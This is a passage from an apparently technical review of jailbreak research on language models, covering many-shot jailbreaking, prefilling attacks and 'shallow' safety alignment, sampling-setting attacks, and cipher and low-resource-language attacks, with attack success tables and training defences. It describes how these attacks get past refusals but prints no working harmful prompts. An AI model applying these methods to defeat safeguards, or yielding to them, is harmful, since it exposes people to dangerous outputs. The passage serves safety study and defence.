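Anil and colleagues fitted this line at successive points in SFT and in reinforcement learning. During both stages the intercept rose and the exponent did not fall. The models became less likely to give a harmful answer with few examples in the prompt, but they learned from harmful examples as fast as before. Reinforcement learning can make all of a model's probabilities more extreme, so the researchers ran further experiments to rule this out as the main reason for the higher intercept.

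They then trained models against many-shot attacks directly. For SFT, they wrote harmless replies to attacks with up to ten examples, and tested the model on attacks with up to 30. For reinforcement learning, they started with a version of Claude Instant that had not yet been through that stage, and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot attacks of up to ten examples. Both methods raised the intercept and left the exponent largely unchanged.

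A higher intercept may be enough to protect a model that accepts only short prompts, but an attacker can lower it again by combining attacks. When Anil and colleagues also asked the model to begin its answer by agreeing, harmful answers became more likely at every prompt length they tested. Larger models may also be more vulnerable. Among Claude 2.0 models of different sizes, all trained with reinforcement learning, the larger ones tended to learn faster from examples.

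The same kind of power law describes in-context learning on harmless tasks, and Anthropic's research summary, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, calls the attack a special case of in-context learning. The similar curves are reasonable evidence of a shared mechanism, though different mechanisms could also produce them. If the mechanism is shared, training it away might also damage the in-context learning that users want.

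Anil and colleagues have no measurement for a pretrained model, because the earliest model in their SFT comparison had already completed a tenth of SFT. Arora and colleagues help fill this gap by comparing the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They treat the prompt as evidence about what kind of text the model has been given. In their account, the model assigns a low prior probability to text in which an assistant answers harmful requests, and each example of such an answer raises that probability.

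Suppose, with invented numbers, that those odds start at one to a million and that each example is twice as likely to appear in the harmful kind of text as in any other. Twenty examples then make the odds about even, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. If safety training cuts the starting odds by a factor of 1,000, the attacker needs about ten more examples.

Arora and colleagues conclude that Meta's training after pretraining lowered the prior for harmful behaviour but not the model's ability to learn that behaviour from examples. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding and extends it to the base model, as the continuation hypothesis predicts. But Meta trained the Instruct version with both SFT and preference training, so the comparison can't separate their effects. In the small synthetic models, where Arora and colleagues controlled the training, modest amounts of SFT also shifted the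 prior and left the model's knowledge of each kind of text mostly intact. The larger models needed more SFT before the prior shifted.

The two formulas imply different amounts of protection from safety training. In the power law, a higher intercept multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs, whereas in the Bayesian formula a lower prior only adds to it. Both fitted the synthetic models' curves about equally well. The Bayesian formula better predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5% (an average error of 0.049, against 0.062), but that is weak evidence for forecasting how hundreds of examples would affect a real chat model.

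### Fine-tuning that flattened the slope

Later work challenged the claim that training can't change the exponent. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) first reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. (Panickssery had also worked on the original paper.) They then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer. The rest were ordinary conversations and number sequences, included to preserve the model's other skills. Half of the attacks used invented markers for user and assistant instead of the usual ones, as an attacker would have to if a service removed the real markers from users' messages.

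The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified the model's answers as appropriate under the longest attacks, which had 28 examples for the third set of harmful requests and 48 for the others. A negative slope means adding more examples still helps the attacker.

| Test set | Appropriate before fine-tuning | Appropriate after | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 56% | 98% | −0.011 |
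| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 99% | +0.010 |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79% | 96% | +0.002 |
| Harmless questions with insulting answers | 4% | 100% | +0.001 |

The fine-tuned model did as well as the original at labelling digits as odd or even, a harmless task that it could infer only from the examples in the prompt. Its scores for general conversation barely changed, and it wrongly refused fewer harmless requests, but the judges preferred the original model's replies in long, harmless conversations. The labelling result weakens the worry that blocking this attack must damage in-context learning, though one task is a narrow test of such a general skill.

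Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flatter slope to the attacks with invented markers. Without these, they say, the model didn't generalise beyond its training set. But the two studies also differ in the length of their attacks, which may matter just as much. Anil and colleagues tested on longer attacks than they trained on (up to 30 examples, compared with up to ten), but Ackerman and Panickssery did not. They trained on attacks with 8 to 49 examples, or up to 65 for insults, and tested with no more than 48.

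On the first set of harmful requests, the slope also remained negative. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to work on these requests at about 256 examples, in a prompt four times as long as the longest they could test. So the fine-tuning considerably slowed the model's learning from harmful examples but may not have stopped it.

### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

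In all of these attacks, the examples show an assistant complying with harmful requests, so the model could be picking up on the compliance or the harmfulness. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated the two by mixing examples of an assistant answering harmful requests with examples of it answering harmless ones. If the model learns only that the assistant complies, both kinds of example should make it more willing to answer a harmful request, but if it learns specifically that the assistant answers harmful requests, the harmless examples should make no difference.

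Dai and Patel tested the finished chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3.1 32B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They placed up to 128 examples, as earlier turns in the conversation, before each of 1,404 harmful requests, and ran every request twice with different examples. The harmful examples came from a pool of 1,492 requests, with answers from a copy of GPT-OSS-20B that no longer refused. The harmless ones came mainly from general conversations. Dai and Patel used WildGuard to count refusals, so their "compliance rate" is the share of responses that WildGuard did not label as refusals.

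The two kinds of example had different effects in every model. With the total number of examples held constant, a larger share of harmful ones made Llama, Olmo and Gemma clearly more compliant. GPT-OSS-20B's compliance rate started low and stayed close to that level throughout. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained it to resist many-shot attacks.

Next, they held the number of harmful examples constant and added harmless ones. They summarised the results with a logistic regression:

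log[ P / (1 − P) ] = β₀ + β₁ · log(N_h + 1) + β₂ · log(N_b + 1)

P is the compliance rate, N_h the number of harmful examples and N_b the number of harmless ones. A positive β₂ means harmless examples make the model more likely to comply with a harmful request. The last column below illustrates the size of each coefficient's effect on a model that complies half the time and then receives 31 harmless examples, assuming natural logarithms.

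| Model | β₂ | Compliance after 31 harmless examples, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | 35% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, final | −0.012, not clearly different from zero | 49% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, DPO | −0.011, not clearly different from zero | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 53% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, SFT | +0.092 | 58% |

Harmless examples made Gemma and Llama considerably safer, although most had nothing to do with safety. In Llama, their effect could outweigh that of harmful examples. Its compliance rate was 10.5 points lower with 48 harmless and 16 harmful examples in the prompt than with no examples, even though none of the 64 example answers was a refusal.

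Dai and Patel compared Olmo at different training stages. After SFT, harmless examples in the prompt made the model more willing to answer harmful requests. This effect was gone after DPO and did not return with RLVR, which further reduced overall compliance. In their abstract, Dai and Patel call preference optimisation the critical stage that prevents the effect, but in discussing the results they say only that it "coincides" with the change. The cautious wording is better because DPO brought new data as well as a new objective, and they compared stages in only one model family.

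The change is probably real. Judging by the published p-values, the gap between the SFT and DPO coefficients is roughly ten times its standard error. That ratio overstates the certainty somewhat, because the same requests recur in every condition, but it is large enough to allow for this. In Tülu 3, by contrast, DPO weakened resistance to role-play. Preference training can evidently make a model less sensitive to one kind of misleading context and more sensitive to another.

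The order of the examples also affected compliance. Dai and Patel arranged 32 harmless and 32 harmful examples in five ways. The three susceptible models complied most often when the harmful examples came last, just before the request, and least often when they came first or in the middle, with harmless ones after them. Compliance was higher with the harmful examples last than with them first, by about 35 points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for Olmo.

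This counts against the simplest Bayesian formula, in which every example of a given kind has the same weight wherever it appears in the prompt. It doesn't explain why harmless examples made Llama and Gemma safer in the main tests, because those examples came before the harmful ones and so didn't separate them from the request. It may, however, help explain why a defence that Anil and colleagues tried was so weak. They put examples of refusals at the start of the prompt, far from the request, and the success rate of an attack with 205 examples fell only from 61% to 54%.

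### Which pattern the model continues

Under the simplest version of the continuation account, a model that has read many compliant answers will write another one. Base models broadly fit this account. The power law persists through SFT and reinforcement learning, which suggests that chat models still have the same underlying tendency. But Llama's behaviour after 64 compliant answers contradicts this account.

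Dai and Patel's experiments with fixed phrases are also hard to reconcile with a general habit of continuing text, which can't predict such different reactions to the same prompt. They started every example answer with the same words, either a neutral "Answer:" or a cheerful offer to help. Llama copied the neutral label in 86.9% of its refusals and the cheerful phrase in 51.5%, so it continued the surface pattern and still refused. Gemma copied the cheerful phrase in 52.1% of the answers in which it complied, but almost never when it refused. Adding that phrase to the examples raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and Olmo and lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma.

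In a more flexible version of the account, the model infers what sort of assistant is speaking and continues in character. Olmo after SFT might take a run of harmless, helpful answers as coming from an assistant who answers anything, while Llama and Gemma might take it as coming from a decent assistant who would refuse a harmful request. An earlier result from Anil and colleagues fits this idea. Examples about discrimination alone didn't make Claude 2.0 answer requests for help with deception, but examples from many other harmful categories did, perhaps because only the varied set suggested a generally unscrupulous assistant. The weakness of this version is that it can accommodate almost any result, since some kind of assistant would fit whether harmless examples raised compliance, lowered it or left it unchanged.

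It also gives later training a much larger role. Pretraining lets a model infer a character from examples, but later training seems to influence which character it infers and whether it goes along with a harmful one. The resistance of GPT-OSS-20B and the fine-tuned Llama model suggests that developers can train a model not to follow harmful examples, at least at the lengths tested so far.

Dai and Patel did not test a base model, but they suggest it as a next step. Running their mixed prompts on Olmo's base model would show where the effect in the SFT model came from. If harmless examples already make the base model more willing to answer harmful requests, the effect came from pretraining, persisted through SFT, and was removed by something in the DPO stage. If they don't, SFT created the effect, which would then support the helpfulness explanation more than the continuation explanation.

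## Forced opening words and changed sampling

Examples in the prompt make a compliant answer more likely, but the model still produces its own first words. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first k tokens of the answer, ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, and the model generates the rest, starting with

p(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

where x is the request. Nothing in this input marks the opening as somebody else's work, so the model continues it just as it would continue its own words.

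This makes prefilling a good test of how much of the base model's behaviour survives chat training. The probability of a harmful answer h₁, h₂, …, hₙ is a product:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(h₂, …, hₙ | x, h₁)

Suppose chat training cuts the first factor to zero and leaves the second as it was in the base model. The chat model would pass any test that uses plain requests, but an attacker who supplied h₁ would fully restore the base model's behaviour. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that real chat models come fairly close to this. They use the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that mainly changes the base model's predictions for the first few tokens of the answer.

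### Base models with a refusal opening

If that is right, starting a base model's answer with the opening words of a refusal should be enough to make the model look safe. Qi and colleagues tested this on the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base, harmful answers | Gemma 7B base, harmful answers |
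|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without a forced opening, the chat versions gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests. Forcing a five-word opening therefore made the base models about as safe as the chat models by this measure. The chat models rely on a few stock openings. Llama 2 Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

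These models evidently learned in pretraining to continue a refusal once it has started, so chat training could make them safe on plain requests just by making the opening words of a refusal likely. But the test doesn't show that the base models went on to refuse properly, because rambling would also count as safe.

### How far into the answer the models differ

To see whether chat training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the two models' predictions at each position in a harmful answer. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write an answer to every HEx-PHI request, fed these answers to both models, and calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at each position k:

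D(k) = Σᵥ π_chat(v | x, y₍<ₖ₎) · log [ π_chat(v | x, y₍<ₖ₎) / π_base(v | x, y₍<ₖ₎) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and y₍<ₖ₎ is the part of the harmful answer before position k. D(k) is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge.

In an invented example, the chat model gives a refusing first word a probability of 99% and the base model gives it 20%. If we treat all other words as one option, the divergence between the models is 1.54. If the chat model has a 10% probability of turning to a refusal later in the answer and the base model has 5%, the divergence at that point is 0.02. The measured divergence for Llama and Gemma was also much higher over the first few tokens than later.

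The curve is good evidence that chat training changed the opening most, but weaker evidence that it left the rest unchanged, because small differences can add up over a long answer. Suppose the chat model has a 1% chance of breaking off to refuse at each position and the base model has a 0.01% chance. The divergence at each position is then below 0.04, which would look close to zero on a graph next to 1.54. But over 200 tokens, the chat model would break off in about 87% of answers and the base model in about 2%.

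The same decline also appears in ordinary answers. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) had chat models write such answers, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token. Qi and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the differences between base and chat models fade as the text gets longer. Some of the decline on harmful answers may therefore occur because any text becomes easier to predict once it is under way.

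Other training methods give different curves. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains a model to reason about safety using verifiable rewards, reports that the model's divergence from the base model stays high throughout its answers to safety prompts but is very low on general ones. With *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the request before deciding whether to answer. Its divergence from an unaligned model is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Safety training can therefore change predictions beyond the first few words. A high divergence doesn't by itself mean a safer model, because it measures how much the predictions changed but not in which direction.

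### Harmful openings on chat models

Qi and colleagues then used the beginnings of the same harmful answers as prefills. Llama 2 7B Chat gave no harmful answers without a prefill. Its ASR was 42.1% with a five-token prefill, rose to 51.5% with ten tokens and 57.0% with 40, then fell to 47.9% with 160. Most of the effect came from the first five tokens, as the shallow account predicts.

However, some resistance probably survives further into the answer. If chat training had changed nothing after the opening, the chat model should give harmful answers as often as its base model does with the same opening. The chat model's rate was 57%, while the base model's was already 68.6% with no help, and a harmful opening would presumably raise that. Without the base model's rate for the same opening, it is hard to say how much resistance remains.

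Qi and colleagues suggest that the weakness arises because neither SFT nor RLHF gives models much practice in recovering from a harmful opening. People who write SFT examples don't normally start giving burglary instructions and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward depends on the model's own answers, and a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening it could learn to recover from.

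Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give another reason why training on complete refusals might still change mainly the opening. They measured the probability that the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to each next token of refusals and harmful answers to 256 requests. In both kinds of answer, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions. Training on a token that the model already predicts well changes the model little. For a token with probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is p − 1, so its size is 0.95 at a probability of 5% and 0.01 at 99%. If the base model can finish a refusal by itself, most of the learning happens at the start.

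They prove a version of this for SFT and DPO, assuming that the later tokens' probabilities are close to 1. The measured probabilities were only around 0.5, where the push is still 0.5, so training should still change the later tokens' probabilities, but more slowly. The proof also assumes that both methods start from the base model, whereas developers usually apply DPO after SFT. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the uneven effect of safety training to gradients that concentrate on early positions.

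Prefilling still works on much newer models. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried 23 kinds of opening, with five versions of each, across 50 models. They used 179 requests, mostly about weapons of mass destruction, and counted a success only if two judges both found the answer harmful. The judges never saw the prefill, so the attacker's words couldn't inflate the success rate. On six large recent models, the best single kind of opening usually succeeded on 74% to more than 90% of requests, with Qwen3-Next Thinking the main exception. When a request counted as a success if any of the 115 openings worked, the rate was close to 100% on nearly all six models and 75% on Qwen3-Next Thinking.

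Those rates describe a persistent attacker, but Struppek and colleagues gave their control condition the same 115 attempts without a prefill. In that condition, DeepSeek-R1 produced at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests, so prefilling could raise its rate by at most 17 percentage points. Most of the other large models answered far fewer requests harmfully without a prefill, and prefilling raised their rates by a large amount.

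### Training a model to turn back

If models fail because they have never seen a refusal follow a harmful beginning, showing them some should help. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, mostly from the red-teaming conversations that Anthropic had released, and paired each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They then trained Llama 2 7B Chat to write the refusal even when the answer had already started badly, minimising

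α · E[ −log π(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log π(y′ | x′) ]

In half of the safety examples, k was zero, which makes them ordinary refusals. In the rest, k was a random number from 1 to 100, so the text might switch abruptly from a list of bomb ingredients to an apology. This is deliberate, because neither human writers nor the model would normally produce such text. The second term trains the model on harmless requests x′ with its original answers y′, to preserve its other skills. α was 0.2.

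The table shows ASR under prefilling for the original model and for versions trained on harmful openings of different maximum lengths.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Original | Trained on up to 5 | Trained on up to 25 | Trained on up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 8.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 30.6% | 6.4% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 41.8% | 15.2% | 4.5% |
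| 160 | 47.9% | 40.0% | 22.7% | 6.7% |

Protection extended somewhat beyond the trained length and then faded. This looks like a gap in the safety data that a few hundred requests can largely close. The model's score on the first version of AlpacaEval fell only slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5.

The version trained on up to 100 tokens also resisted attacks it hadn't trained on. With suffixes found by GCG, ASR fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench and from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI. These rates are averages over the three most successful of ten searches, so they are close to the worst case. A suffix search optimizes only for an agreeing first phrase, so a model that can still refuse after that phrase is harder to exploit. But some suffixes still worked, so learning to recover from plainly harmful openings doesn't fully protect against them. An attack that hides requests in code also still had an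 ASR of 53.5%, down from 82.5%.

Some of these gains might have come simply from training on more refusals. Lyu and colleagues tested this for prefilling. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 2 7B Chat on plain refusals, on refusals after a harmful opening, and on refusals after a harmful passage inserted partway through a refusal. They then tested all three versions against prefilling and against insertion attacks, in which the model continues from the start of a proper refusal followed by a short harmful passage.

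| Further training | Prefilling, 25 tokens | Prefilling, 100 tokens | Insertion, 25 tokens | Insertion, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Refusals after an inserted harmful passage | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training on more ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable, so the unusual examples must have produced the protection. The high ASR for insertion also complicates the idea of shallow alignment. In the top row, the model had often written much of a refusal before the harmful passage appeared, yet it followed the passage anyway. The weakness therefore extends beyond the start of an answer, and recent harmful text can apparently outweigh an earlier refusal.

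### Protecting the first tokens during later fine-tuning

Shallow alignment would also explain why fine-tuning removes safety so quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, its ASR went from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and its predictions changed most for the first few tokens. They therefore designed a fine-tuning objective that holds those predictions near their original values. It minimises

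−Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log σ( βₜ · log [ π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π_chat(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ] )

where π_chat is the chat model before fine-tuning and βₜ sets the strength of the constraint at position t. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient at each position has an extra weight:

wₜ = 2σ( βₜ · log [ π_chat(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ] )

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model makes the training token more likely than the old model did. When a token is ten times as likely, the weight is about 0.02 if β is 2, but 0.89 if β is 0.1. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the others, so learning soon stops at the start of the answer and continues almost normally for the rest.

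After complete fine-tuning on the harmful examples, Llama's ASR was 4.6% with this objective and 88.9% with the ordinary one. Gemma's rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. Constraining the first five tokens was therefore enough to preserve most refusals. A weak constraint at every position gave Llama almost no protection (86.2%). A strong constraint at every position protected it (0.5%) but also stopped it from learning, and its accuracy after fine-tuning on school mathematics was 2.1%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

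The result is less clear for harmless fine-tuning data. Training on dialogue summaries with the ordinary objective raised ASR to 23.4%, while the constrained objective kept it to 3.2%. But the constrained runs also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, and this change alone cut the ordinary objective's ASR to 3.8%. Without the gradual increase, the constrained objective's ASR reached 23.1%. On the harmful examples, the gradual increase did not lower ASR for ordinary fine-tuning.

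Qi and colleagues tested this objective against fine-tuning but not against prefilling, suffixes or changed sampling. There is little reason to expect it to help with those, because the objective preserves the chat model's existing predictions, including its tendency to continue a harmful opening.

### Changed sampling settings

An attacker can sometimes get past the refusal opening without writing anything, by changing the sampling settings. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and these settings determine how a program picks one. Temperature T divides the model's scores z, making the probability of token i proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), so a higher T raises the probability of unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling limits the choice to the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling limits it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

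Huang and colleagues attacked models by varying these settings in 2023. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama 2 7B Chat with 20 temperatures, nine values of k and 20 values of p, and kept the most harmful answer to each request. ASR was 54.9% on HEx-PHI and 84.3% on MaliciousInstruct, the set of requests Huang and colleagues had used. At the usual settings, the model had given no harmful answers to HEx-PHI, even without its safety system message.

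Much of that increase comes from the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one of 50 independent attempts will do so about 64% of the time. The usual settings include a top-p of 0.6, which also makes the model look safer than it is. If a refusing word has a probability above 60%, the program always picks it. A test at those settings can't distinguish a model that refuses 65% of the time from one that refuses 99.99% of the time.

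*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) used a search program to look for harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B under different sampling rules. The program found them for more than 90% of requests at every top-k setting, but for noticeably fewer with top-p. This makes sense if the refusing word is very likely but not certain, because top-p then discards the alternatives, while top-k always keeps a few, however unlikely.

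On the shallow account, one unlucky token diverts the model from a refusal, and the model then tends to continue what it has started. The recovery training fits this account well, since it cut the ASR of the sampling attack to 11.3% on HEx-PHI and 1.0% on MaliciousInstruct. But half of its safety examples were ordinary refusals, so it may also have made the model more likely to open with a refusal. The final rates don't show whether the model recovered from bad openings or produced fewer of them.

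Using the attack on a base model would reveal little. Llama 2 7B's base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests in ordinary sampling, and taking the worst of dozens of answers would probably push the rate close to 100%. Sampling from a chat model can show how much probability chat training left on openings other than a refusal.

### Inherited continuation or trained coherence

The evidence fits the continuation hypothesis quite well. Base models already complete a refusal when given its opening words, and their predictions become more confident once a refusal or a harmful answer has begun. Later in a harmful answer, chat models make fairly similar predictions to their base models.

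Later training stages also reward coherence. In the thousands of helpful answers used for fine-tuning, "Sure, here is" is nearly always followed by the promised content, and in preference training an answer that contradicted its own first sentence would usually lose. This training could strengthen the habit inherited from pretraining or even replace it, and a finished chat model would behave in much the same way.

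Some results suggest that later training does play a part. GPT-OSS 120B writes out an analysis before it answers. When Struppek and colleagues put their standard openings into that analysis, together they succeeded on only 25% of requests. An opening that imitated the model's own safety analysis but declared the request safe succeeded on 92.2%. The format of that safety analysis almost certainly comes from later training, so the attack appears to exploit a habit learned there. In *Sockpuppetting* (2026), one opening succeeded on 98% of requests to a Qwen model, compared with just over 60% for the next best, but it was much less effective on Llama and Gemma. The three models differ in both pretraining and chat training, so either could explain the difference.

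The words also have to be in the right place. *Prefill-level Jailbreak* (2025) compared its prefills with two controls, an irrelevant opening and extra text at the end of the prompt, and both were far less effective. This rules out the explanation that any disturbance is enough to jailbreak the model, but a habit learned in pretraining and one learned in later training would both produce this result.

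Giving the same harmful openings to the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints of one model, such as Olmo 3 or Tülu 3, would help to separate the effects of SFT and DPO. No published study seems to have done this. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) plots prefilling success against prefill length for Llama 3.2 1B, but it compares only the base and Instruct versions, so it can't show what changed at SFT or DPO.

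If the base model continues harmful openings as often as the later checkpoints do, pretraining is enough to explain why the attack works. A higher rate after SFT or DPO would mean that later training also contributes. Safety data could hide this increase by lowering the rate, so the comparison should include a model tuned without safety data.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) measures prefilling by the change in attack success rate (ΔASR). This shows how much an attacker gains, but it could mislead in a comparison of base and chat models. Suppose prefilling raises the base model's rate from 70% to 90% and the chat model's from 0% to 57%. The chat model's gain is larger, but the base model continues harmful openings more often. To find out where this tendency comes from, researchers should compare the rates after the prefill. They should also compare the probability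 that each checkpoint gives to the same harmful continuation, so that a base model's clumsy writing doesn't count as resistance.

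## Attacks that depend on skills or habits learned after pretraining

Prefilling only requires a model to continue text. Other attacks work only if the model has further skills. If an attacker uses Base64 to encode a question about breaking into a locked house, for example, the model must recognise the encoding, decode it, treat the result as a request and then answer. If it fails at any of these steps, it gives no harmful answer, whether or not it tends to refuse harmful requests.

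The attacks in this table depend to different degrees on decoding and on instruction-following, which here means treating the decoded text as a request. The ability to decode tends to grow with the scale of a model and its pretraining, while instruction-following grows with tuning. A base model might be able to decode Base64 and still continue with another line of it, because files on the web contain long blocks of Base64.

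| Attack | Capability needed | Instruction-following needed |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Decoding the request, and sometimes encoding the answer | Answering the decoded text instead of extending it |
| Translation into a rare language | Reading and writing that language | Answering requests in that language |
| Past-tense rewording | Ordinary English | Answering a question |
| Role-play | Writing in a character's voice | Taking on the role when told to, and keeping to it |
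| Harmless formatting constraint | Very little | Obeying the constraint while answering |

### Encoded requests

Wei and colleagues tried the same attacks on GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They labeled the answers to 32 harmful requests by hand as harmful, refused or unclear (answers that missed the point of the request). They also applied every attack to one harmless question, whose answer is "unicorn".

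| Attack | GPT-4: harmful / refused / unclear | GPT-4: harmless question | GPT-3.5 Turbo: harmful / refused / unclear | GPT-3.5 Turbo: harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 request and answer | 34% / 66% / 0% | Correct | 3% / 6% / 91% | Wrong |
| Strongest combination, including Base64 | 94% / 3% / 3% | Correct | 3% / 0% / 97% | Wrong |
| ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places | 16% / 22% / 62% | Correct | 6% / 19% / 75% | Wrong |
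| Sensitive words split into fragments | 34% / 38% / 28% | Correct | 9% / 53% / 38% | Correct |
| AIM, a popular role-play prompt | 75% / 19% / 6% | Correct | 97% / 3% / 0% | Correct |

The strongest combination broke GPT-4 on nearly every request and GPT-3.5 Turbo on one. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely refused under this attack, but it also couldn't answer a harmless question, so the attack's low success rate is a sign of incompetence. Under role-play, which both models could manage, GPT-3.5 Turbo was easier to break than GPT-4. Comparing the models only on Base64 would therefore have made GPT-3.5 Turbo look safer, even though it was the less capable model.

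Wei and colleagues attribute this to mismatched generalisation, because Base64 is a skill that the safety data don't cover. The comparison supports the part of their explanation about capability, but it can't show which training stage produced the habit of following encoded instructions, because the two models differ in size, pretraining and safety training.

GPT-4 gave 11 harmful answers when the request and the answer were both in Base64, three when only the request was, and two when only the answer was. Wei and colleagues conclude that encoding the request matters more than encoding the answer, but a difference of one answer is hardly enough to show that. Encoding the answer may help the attack because chat training concentrates refusal in the first few words of an answer, and a Base64 answer starts with different tokens.

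If a model never gives a harmful answer to a request that it can't read, then

ASR = P(decodes the request) × P(answers harmfully, given that it decoded the request)

Capability raises the first factor and safety training should lower the second. ROT13 had a 16% success rate against GPT-4, but most of the other answers were unclear. In one published example, a model misread a request about unlicensed guns and recommended websites for unlicensed fonts. GPT-4 clearly answered or refused only 12 of the ROT13 requests, and it answered five of those (42%) harmfully. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that ROT13 mostly failed on the first factor. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) found the same pattern with two other ciphers, whose success rates rose when the researchers counted only the requests that the model had deciphered correctly.

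The first factor has since grown. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy five of Anthropic's Claude models lost on multiple-choice science questions under 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its usual accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. In transcripts from the hardest benchmark, decoding a question correlated strongly (0.793) with answering it correctly, and Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Adversarial suffixes, which leave the question readable, barely reduced any model's accuracy.

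A model that can't read a multiple-choice question can still guess, so Haiku probably failed to decode more often than the losses indicate. The experiment also measures only what a model can do under a jailbreak, not whether it would refuse a harmful request. But for the strongest models, the first factor now seems to be close to 1 for many ciphers, so their resistance to these ciphers has to come from safety training.

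Automatic scoring can make ciphers look weaker than they are. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) rewords each of its harmful requests in 20 ways, including four encodings and five non-English languages. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* applied all 20 to 17 systems and warns that the scoring procedure decodes every answer to an encoded request, even if the model replied in plain English. Decoding turns a harmful plain-English answer into noise, which the judge marks as unfulfilled. A base model would probably reply in the expected cipher less often than a chat model, so this error would affect its scores more.

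No published study seems to have sent encoded harmful requests to the base, SFT and preference-trained versions of the same model, but one has done something fairly similar with translated requests.

### Translated requests

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) showed that an attacker could get past GPT-4's refusals by translating a request into a low-resource language, one with little text available for training. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) investigated the source of this weakness. They machine-translated harmful requests to cover five high-resource languages, including English, and five low-resource ones, such as Hausa and Urdu. They sent the requests to four versions of Llama 2 7B: the base model, their own SFT model, an RLHF model trained from that, and Meta's official chat model. They trained their own models on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset,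 translated into all the languages.

GPT-4 sorted the answers as harmful, refused or irrelevant. The researchers then computed two rates:

harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + refused)

following rate = (harmful + refused) / all answers

Multiplying the two gives the approximate share of all answers that were harmful, which the last two columns show.

| Llama 2 7B | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource | Harmful share of all answers, high-resource | Harmful share of all answers, low-resource |
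|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% | 26% | 20% |
| SFT | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% | 22% | 20% |
| SFT, then RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% | 22% | 18% |
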